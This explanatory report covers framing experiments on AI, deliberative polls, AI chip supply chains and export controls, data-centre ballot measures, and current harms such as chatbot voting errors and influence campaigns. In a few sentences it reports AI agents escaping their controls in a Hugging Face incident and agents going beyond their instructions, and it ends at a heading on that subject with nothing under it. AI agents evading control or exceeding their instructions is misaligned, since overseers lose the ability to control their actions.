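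*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment in which an AI think tank helped send emails about AI policy to more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Compared with emails that only introduced the think tank, those containing expert information raised engagement by 28%, and those containing a story raised it by 34%. Ethical and economic arguments worked equally well. According to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), this was true in both parties. Legislators therefore seem willing to hear about ethical harms, but the experiment did not test whether existential risk would draw their attention away from those harms.

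Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction gets too little response. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such talk has failed to produce sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for advocacy and communications organisations, which gives them an interest in finding messages that work, but also a reason to test those messages honestly.

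Present and future risks have also become harder to separate. Participants in 2024 were judging a loss of human control that most of them knew only from fiction or forecasts. Since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a news report about AI agents escaping their controls can describe both an immediate harm and the risk of worse ones, so the same experiment might give different results today.

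### Names, metaphors and human-like language

Some experiments keep the facts the same and change only the name of the technology. Employers and public agencies use software to help make decisions about people, and writers call it an algorithm, a computer program or AI. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer and colleagues varied the term in two studies, with 397 and 622 participants. The term affected what properties people thought the system had and how fair and trustworthy they found it, but not how well they thought it could do its task.

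The result makes polling harder, because people might report different levels of trust in the same software depending on whether pollsters call it "AI" or a "computer program". A company could also choose whichever term its customers like best.

The metaphor used to describe a chatbot can affect how much people like using it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) mentions experiments that described a chatbot as a book, a dog, a toddler or a trained professional. In a 2020 study of this kind, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people talk to what they believed was a chatbot, though a human was secretly writing its replies. People liked it better and were more willing to use it again when the researchers had compared it to something less competent, such as a toddler. A further study found that metaphors suggesting high competence were better at attracting new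 users. Describing a chatbot as highly competent may therefore attract users but leave them disappointed.

The largest recent test of human-like language found that it had very little effect on people's views of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Half the versions used human-like language. For example, one said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control, whether AI will replace workers, whether safety tests help, and whether AI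 is good for society.

For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the combined results favoured human-like wording making little or no difference. The results were inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. Hou and colleagues caution that any effect may be too small for them to detect, or may build up over years of reading.

Another 97 participants read "Doomsday", a packet of published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the effect on society, the hypothesis that opinions had changed predicted the data about 147,000 times better than the hypothesis that they had not. This figure does not measure how much opinions changed.

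The result for safety testing is less secure, with a Bayes factor of 37. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the later questions may have been harder to answer confidently. This does not bias the comparison between groups in the main experiment, because every group answered the same questions. But the researchers compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. These readers' views on losing control of AI did not clearly change, although they had just read about catastrophic risks, and the evidence pointed to little or no change in their views on workers being replaced.

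Langer's participants read short descriptions in which the system's name may have been one of the few clues to what it was. Hou's participants read several pages of facts, which probably influenced them more than the verbs did. The studies also measured different things. Neither finding supports the idea that journalists can correct public misunderstanding of AI just by avoiding words like "thinks", though a writer may still prefer a plainer verb because it is more accurate.

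People also bring their own descriptions of AI to what they read. Anthis and colleagues combined millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with interviews with 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found that disagreements about AI fall into three broad debates:

- **Method:** whether people build AI from explicit rules, or its abilities emerge as developers add more computing power.
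- **Mind:** whether AI is a tool or something closer to a humanlike coworker or companion.
- **Morality:** how people should use AI, and especially whether to speed up its development or slow it down.

The professionals used these frames to keep up with the volume of news, explain their work to friends and family, decide who is responsible for AI's effects, and weigh one goal against another. Anthis and colleagues warn that it can be hard to promote a nuanced position when people fall back on a familiar frame. Because the interviewees all worked with AI, the study is better evidence of how specialists talk than of how everyone else does.

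*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Myra Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI. The answers ranged from "tool" to "thief". On the whole, Americans saw AI as warm and competent, and increasingly so over time. They were also trying chatbots during this period, so news coverage may not explain the increase.

### Does talk of a race make people want to win it?

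No good experiment has tested the effect of framing AI as a race with China. To do so, researchers would have to give some people an account of AI developments that presents them as a race, and others an account of the same developments that doesn't.

The closest attempt is several years old and did not make that comparison. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told every participant that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article, which took one of three forms:

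- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated their agreement with two statements, one for investing more in military AI even if it worsened the arms race, and one for cooperating with China even if the United States gave up some advantages. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, according to GovAI, but did not significantly increase support for cooperation.

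The nationalist article may have had no effect because even the control group had already read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore shows that one more argument for racing added little, but the race frame could still be harmful. Musk's warning had an effect and Hawking's did not, but the reason is unclear because the articles differed in emphasis as well as in speaker. With three articles and two statements, one of the six comparisons could also have shown an effect by chance.

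Participants weakly supported both racing and cooperating. They did not see the two as opposites, and their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Polls still find this mix of views. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* cites a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, most of whom wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Most also preferred stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive. When a later poll by the same firm mentioned that America could lose ground to China, more Republicans still supported regulation than opposed it.

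Other experiments have tested whether an AI system's origin affects what people think of it. In *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, Cheng (2026) found that messages about a foreign technological threat lowered people's positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. In another experiment, Cheng presented the same model as domestic, as the product of a rival power or as the work of an international open-source community. Cheng concludes that people judge AI by the country it represents as well as by what it can do. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu report a pilot in which 199 Americans were less willing for their government to encourage a technology when it was foreign. The pilot is too small to be strong evidence, and the effect was no longer statistically clear in a more detailed analysis.

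These experiments suggest that talk of rivalry could make people distrust Chinese AI. They do not show that it makes people want fewer safety rules for American AI, which the companies using the race frame have often asked for. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does. In its experiment, participants in seven countries judged packages of AI rules with randomly combined features. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Their preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, where talk of a race might be expected to make people want their own country to act alone.

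The race frame may matter more among the people who build AI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The researchers attribute unsafe choices to early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. They had also expected the level of risk and each person's willingness to take risks to affect choices, but found no support for either effect. If the fear of falling behind affects real developers in the same way, telling them that a rival is catching up could make them less careful, whatever the public thinks. But the participants played a simplified game for small stakes, and the experiment did not test whether describing AI development as a race changes behaviour.

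### What limits these effects?

Most framing experiments show people one side of an argument, but news readers usually see several. In a 2007 study, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave participants competing arguments about limits on urban growth and about a rally by a hate group. When people read both sides, the stronger argument tended to influence their opinions more, and repeating a weak argument did little to make it more persuasive. A company's framing of AI may therefore have less effect in a newspaper that also quotes its critics than in an experiment that presents only the company's side.

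Effects can also fade. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Zhang and Dafoe all questioned people right after they read, so their results do not show what people thought a week later. Research on other subjects suggests that some of the effect would remain. Alexander Coppock and colleagues found in 2018 that newspaper opinion pieces still influenced readers a month later, though less than at first. When Chong and Druckman showed people opposing messages over several weeks, the most recent one usually had the most influence. So old headlines about AI may matter less than recent ones, unless newspapers keep repeating them.

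Trust in the speaker matters too. In a 2001 experiment, Druckman found that an argument about government help for the poor changed opinions when it came from the general and statesman Colin Powell, but not when it came from the talk-show host Jerry Springer. Since Americans trust independent experts far more than AI companies, the same warning would probably persuade more people if it came from a university than from a chief executive. Researchers could test this for the race frame by using the method of *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* (2025), which took real messages about the threat from China and randomly varied whether they came from Joe Biden or Donald Trump.

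People's existing views and their own experience also limit how much a text can change what they think. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's last experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a reference already knows that chatbots make mistakes. Hardly anyone has personal experience of superintelligence or Chinese military AI, so descriptions may have more influence there. Hoes and Gilardi's results fit that idea, since headlines about existential risk changed beliefs about AI's capacity for catastrophe more than beliefs about familiar harms. However, nobody has tested it directly.

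### What happens when people hear both sides?

Participants in deliberation studies get much more information than a headline provides. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the best-known kind, the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree. The researchers then repeat the survey. In past polls, average opinions often changed substantially and participants learned more about the subject. Opposing sides sometimes moved closer together on complicated policy questions, though this was less likely on issues closely tied to people's identity.

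In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll about AI chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). The poll had two sessions of about three hours each. According to Democracy Technologies, participants met in groups of about 8 to 12, voted on which questions to ask, and put the chosen ones to a panel of six AI experts.

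The Americans became slightly more positive about AI. NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that the share of the 393 participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, a net change of about 18 people. Others may have changed their minds in opposite directions and cancelled out. This is a small shift in overall opinion after six hours of reading, discussion and expert advice, though Chang and colleagues found larger changes on some specific proposals.

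Other exercises have moved people towards approval. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), participants discussed how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. Afterwards, more of them thought the public had useful insights to offer. In a later round, support for a proposed policy rose each time people evaluated its clauses. They may have found the policy better than they expected, or grown attached to something they had spent time improving.

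The organisers of a deliberation can influence its outcome without saying anything false. At Meta's next forum on AI, in October 2024, one question was "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?", according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). This wording takes for granted that agents should provide them. A forum in November 2025 with 503 people in India and the United States also involved Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and other companies, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). Its questions were how people should use AI agents and where users saw the most value in them, not whether a company should build a given agent.

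The choice of experts matters for a similar reason. AI researchers are much more optimistic about AI than the public, so a panel drawn mostly from them might make participants more optimistic even if every answer were accurate. A panel that also included trade unionists or people harmed by AI systems might make participants less optimistic. An organiser could test this by randomly assigning groups to different panels.

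A comparison group would also help separate the effects of discussion from those of the news. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss Colorado's law on software that makes decisions about consumers. The researchers compared both groups with control groups. They also chose a subject that let participants weigh particular rules, which gives lawmakers more useful information than the percentage of people who feel positive about AI.

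## What would a public debate about AI hardware cover?

A public debate about AI hardware would cover choices as concrete as the rules in Colorado's law, such as whether a town should approve a data centre, who should pay for its power lines and which countries may buy the chips inside it. American voters considered the first two in November 2026. They hear much less about the rest of the supply chain, although a few companies control most of it.

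### From chip design to cooling water

AI models run on chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Nvidia designs most of these chips, along with CUDA, the software programmers use to control them. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom, which shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Competition authorities have to decide whether it matters that so many AI companies depend on one supplier for both chips and software.

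Factories print a chip's circuits onto silicon with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with it. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. American policy to limit China's access to advanced chips therefore depends on the Netherlands, a much smaller country whose voters could reasonably ask what they get in return for the lost sales.

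Most of the factories that make advanced AI chips belong to TSMC and are in Taiwan, which China claims. A war or blockade could cut off almost everyone's supply of new AI chips. Governments can pay for factories elsewhere as insurance, and in 2022 Congress set aside $39 billion to support chip-making in the United States. Taxpayers have to judge how much to spend on this protection.

AI processors need memory that can deliver data fast enough to keep up with them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory in stacks, and TSMC does much of the packaging that joins it to the processor in one unit. Since 2025, memory makers have shifted production towards AI, and ordinary computer memory has become much more expensive. Governments have mostly let the market decide how to divide production between the two, so people who buy laptops and phones help pay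 for the AI boom without having any say in it.

Companies then install the chips in data centres. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that between 2022 and 2025 customers bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022), and that about 9 million of these are available to rent. Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave own many of them. Town and county councils usually decide whether a company may build on a given site, and state and local governments decide whether it gets a tax break.

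The chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat. Evaporating water removes that heat cheaply. Sealed systems use much less water but often more electricity, so a town in a dry region may prefer one even if it puts more strain on the grid. Utilities build the power lines, and state regulators decide how to divide the cost between the data centre and the utility's other customers.

### Can governments regulate AI by counting chips?

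Compute (processing power) limits how many organisations can build a frontier model and how many copies they can run. Someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it. The roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident also needed chips, and a company with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many agents.

Governments can count chips more easily than software. Anyone can copy a program in minutes, but advanced AI chips come from a few factories and need a building with a large power connection. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that specialists compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by an H100's. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, software for Chinese chips is unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs, so a Chinese chip that counts as one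 H100 may do less work than an H100.

Some laws cover AI models based on how much compute was used to train them. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have controlled exports of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model.

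In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of these models may therefore fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, which suggests that the law's compute threshold is too high. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in capability.

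An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 30,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million, which many large companies and governments could afford. Like DeepSeek's $6 million figure, this would exclude the cost of earlier research.

Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) summarises Kaplan's main comparison. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored only 137. o1 and o3 improved mainly through reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which the model practises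 tasks and successful behaviour is reinforced. The comparison shows that pretraining loss is a poor guide to capability. It doesn't fully separate the effect of better methods from that of extra compute, because reinforcement learning also uses chips.

The disclosure alarmed some people who want to enforce an international agreement by monitoring chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for most such proposals, since clusters too small to attract inspectors might already be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that new methods had roughly tripled what each operation achieves. If one of Anthropic's strongest models originally took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a rival using the new methods would still need 10²⁶ to match it. Inspectors could still find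 the rival's cluster, but they would have to look for clusters a third as large.

Better algorithms also depend on hardware, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, whereas doubling both inputs doubles it. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to add research chips as AI made its staff more productive. Accounting for those chips lowers the share of the company's acceleration attributed to AI from METR's figure of 80% to under half. The exact share depends on assumptions about how much Anthropic scaled up, but the general point fits Kaplan's description of compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Governments can still slow AI by limiting chips, but a fixed limit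 on the size of a single training run will cover less and less of what matters.

### What American chip controls restrict

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American system, and for chips it considers who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are going. In May 2026 it confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary even if the subsidiary is outside China, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

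Officials sometimes grant these licences. Since January 2026, Nvidia has been able to apply to sell its H200 chips to China. The total processing power it exports must not exceed half of what it ships to US customers, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment and buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

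Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries instead of importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A cluster that size would need about ten years to do 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies even to customers with far less compute than they would need to train a frontier model.

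Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by spreading chips across several sites. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. American rules now reach, for example, a Chinese company that rents a thousand H100s in Malaysia. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It formally scraps most of the Biden-era rule, including its controls on exporting model weights (the numbers that training produces).

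The official announcement (BIS, 2026) includes none of these numbers. It uses President Trump's term, "super intelligence (SI) chips", although companies have rented out similar chips for years.

### How many chips reach China anyway?

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news investigations that they had moved nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, its estimate runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. The low estimate would be about a fifth of that compute, and the high estimate more than half.

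Trade records also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Two countries can classify the same goods differently, so the mismatch doesn't prove smuggling. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses company and Chinese government records as well as trade data, and identifies purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia as likely routes. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together supply almost half of China's AI compute.

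Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that he saw no evidence of chip smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he conceded to a Senate committee that it had happened, "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He insisted that Nvidia had followed the law and said it had no proof that Megaspeed, a large customer in Singapore, had smuggled chips. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after the company blocked some inspections.

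Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records a hearing that was supposed to be about export controls. The chairman, Tim Scott, opened it by declaring that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". Senators then repeatedly asked Huang about an alleged affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom the government reportedly suspects of spying. Such a relationship would matter if it affected sales, but asking about it doesn't help establish whether smugglers supply a fifth of China's compute or half.

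How much of China's compute is smuggled affects policy. If it is half, the controls are failing to stop many chips, and Congress could reasonably either spend more on enforcement or abandon the controls. But smuggling is also a sign that the controls hurt, because buyers have little reason to use smugglers if they can get equally good chips legally. The Chip Security Act, one of two bipartisan bills, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. This would help more with chips that cross a border illegally than with hidden ownership. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners.

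### How much electricity and water does AI use?

AI companies describe their largest data centres in gigawatts, which measure how fast a site uses electricity. A 1-gigawatt site running at full load for a year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. An average American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so the site uses the same amount as about 834,000 homes. At a more realistic 80% of full load, it uses the same amount as about 667,000 homes.

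The same activity can sound trivial or enormous, depending on the unit.

| What the figure measures | Electricity | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A typical text prompt to Google's Gemini, as Google reported in 2025 | 0.24 watt-hours | A microwave oven running for about a second |
| A 1-gigawatt site at full load for a year | 8.76 terawatt-hours | 834,000 American homes |
| All US data centres in 2023, as estimated by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 176 terawatt-hours | 4.4% of US electricity use |

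A 1-gigawatt site could answer 100 billion of those prompts a day, or about 12 for every person on Earth. The figure for one prompt is useful to someone who feels guilty about using a chatbot, but it leaves out training, the number of prompts, and agents that work for hours on one request. The figure for a site matters most to its neighbours, because power lines and generators have to serve a particular place. One such site would use more electricity than Vermont, but only about 0.2% of the US total. The national figure for data centres includes video streaming, banking and all their other work, and it is already old. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of new AI chips doubles every nine months, though newer chips also do more with each watt.

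Published comparisons of data centres' water use can be wrong by a factor of about a thousand. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. Google's permit allowed up to 169 litres a second, or about 5.3 billion litres a year. If that were a thousand times what the residents used, each of them would have lived on a sixth of a litre a day. The writer Andy Masley questioned the claim in November 2025, and Hao corrected it. She had apparently read the figure for the residents' consumption as litres when it was in cubic metres, which contain 1,000 litres each. At its permitted maximum, the site would have used roughly as much water as the residents did, which would still have been a good reason to object during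 a drought.

The effect on electricity bills is harder to measure. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, pays power plants in advance to be available. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres. Yet Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that in the years up to 2024, states where electricity demand grew tended to have smaller price rises. Both findings make sense because a new customer helps pay for existing lines and plants, which lowers everyone's share, until demand outgrows them and somebody has to pay for new ones.

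### What voters decided in November 2026

The side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46 of the 47 local ballot measures that *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) tracked in ten states on 3 November, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the council's rezoning of 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) also describes dozens of communities voting on restrictions.

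Voters seem to have responded more to what a ballot measure would do than to its wording. Lundry suggests that the words "data center" on the ballot increased opposition to data centres, because restrictions averaged 76% support in measures that used the words and 64% in the nine that didn't. But by his figures, five of those nine proposed general procedures, such as adopting zoning, and averaged 51%. The other four must have averaged about 80%, more than the measures that named data centres.

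National polls show growing opposition to local data centres. In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), the share of Americans against a data centre within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. Exit polls by NBC and CBS each found 76% of voters opposed to one in their community, while Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published after the election, put local opposition at 57%. Opposition also increases closer to home. Stockton University found New Jersey voters evenly split on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town.

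It is less clear how many votes for Congress this changed. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but in a survey that OpenAI paid for, 3% named data centres as their most important issue. The pollsters in the OpenAI survey also asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. OpenAI presumably prefers the lower number, but because the halves were chosen at random, the 24-point difference is good evidence that the question's form changed the answer.

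Lundry thinks voters were angry about the cost of living, and data centres were a part of it they could see and vote against. In the same OpenAI-funded survey, 23% of respondents chose higher electricity bills as a worry about data centres, 15% chose harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water. But money may not win people over. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that President Trump's "data center dividend" appears to have backfired.

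Opposition looks even stronger at public meetings. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 90% of public comments at hundreds of local meetings were against new projects. People who attend council meetings are usually unhappy about something, so the polls are a better guide to what most residents think.

### What specialists and neighbours could tell each other

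Specialists debate hardware questions that seldom make the news, including whether a chip can prove its location without exposing its owner's data, whether cloud companies should have to identify their customers as banks do, and how quickly a compute threshold goes out of date. These questions are technical, but a reporter could explain the one about cloud customers in a sentence. ChinaTalk argues that without such checks, the American government cannot know who is using the chips it tries to control.

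People who study compute often measure a data centre in H100-equivalents and overlook what it is like to live beside one. Residents worry about noise, diesel generators, tax breaks and deals that officials negotiate in private. In the OpenAI-funded survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centres themselves. A cleaner cooling system doesn't address the complaint of residents who wanted to be consulted.

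Local decisions can also have consequences that aren't on the ballot. If American towns turn data centres away, companies may build some of them abroad, where American inspectors have less authority and the chips may be easier to divert. That risk doesn't justify accepting a bad deal, and towns have ways to get a better one. Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a rule requiring developers to post a bond before seeking a tax break for a very large data centre. But a council can't test the models that a data centre will run, so people who oppose one because they think AI is dangerous also need a state or national government to act.

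### Robots

AI's hardware includes robots in factories, warehouses and homes as well as the computers in data centres. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, 54% of which went to China. Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, but developers are now using AI models to let robots follow spoken instructions and handle unfamiliar objects. A robot's mistake may injure someone nearby, whereas people can often correct a chatbot's before acting on it. Lawmakers will have to decide who pays for such injuries and whether every robot needs an off switch that works without its software.

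The United States can restrict chip exports to China because China depends on American technology, but American robot makers depend on China for the strong rare-earth magnets in their robots' motors. China makes about nine-tenths of these magnets, and in April 2025 it began to require export licences for some of them. Elon Musk said the controls had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot.

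## What would a public debate about harms already occurring cover?

Most of the harm that AI already does is harder to locate than a data centre, which its neighbours can sometimes vote on. For example, one person might miss a voting deadline because of a chatbot, and a graduate might not find a job because employers used AI instead of advertising one. The two probably live in different towns, and may never learn that AI played a part.

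The debate would cover applied harms, meaning damage from AI systems already in use. People rely on wrong answers, and organisations make automated decisions that are biased or hard to challenge. Governments and criminals deliberately misuse AI, and AI agents sometimes go beyond their instructions. Widespread use also affects who gets hired and which skills people keep. A rule that fixes one of these problems may not help with the others.

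### Wrong answers about voting

In October 2026, just before the US midterm elections, the consultancy Dewey Square Group asked seven chatbots voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

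According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic replied that the researchers had run some tests through a developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared this interface with the ordinary website and found similar answers.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports an earlier test, from June, in which six chatbots answered questions about voting in ten states. On ordinary questions, 18% of the answers in Spanish were inaccurate or outdated, compared with 12% in English. Meta's chatbot twice gave the wrong date for election day.

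The researchers counted only that 12% as likely to seriously mislead English-speaking voters. Another 16% were incomplete, which under the study's coding rules means they could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. By that definition, about 28% of the English answers could have made someone lose their vote. But the researchers deliberately included states that had recently changed their rules, where chatbots are more likely to be out of date.

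Neither test shows how many people lost a vote. A wrong answer does this harm only if a voter asks the question, believes the answer and doesn't check it. Lawmakers could debate whether to require chatbots to link every answer about voting to the state's official website, which would at least make checking easier.

### Decisions that are hard to challenge

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used a model to choose which housing benefit claims to review for fraud and error. In a pilot, 64% of the claims the model rated high-risk were wrong. Once the department used it widely, the share fell to about a third. Over three years, officials therefore investigated roughly 200,000 people whose claims were correct, according to figures the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and the *Guardian* reported in 2024.

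Ministers could still defend the model if it found more errors than officials would have found by choosing claims at random. But the people it wrongly flagged had to prove they were entitled to money they were already receiving, and many probably didn't know a model had selected them. A public debate could cover whether agencies should have to tell people when a model selects them, and who can overrule it. It would also help if every agency published the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong.

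### Deliberate misuse

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns. Iranian operators had invented seven Western journalists and used them to publish nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

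It is hard to tell how much AI added to either campaign. Those employees wrote much of what the centre published. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operators made fake leaked documents with ChatGPT but seem to have used it mostly for reports to their superiors. False stories placed in established media also appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts, and propagandists were fooling editors long before chatbots existed.

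In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) tries to measure "uplift", the extra harm that someone does by using AI. That is the right thing to measure, but it requires guessing what they would have done without it. The seven invented journalists and 100 articles show how large the Iranian campaign was, but not how much harm AI added.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

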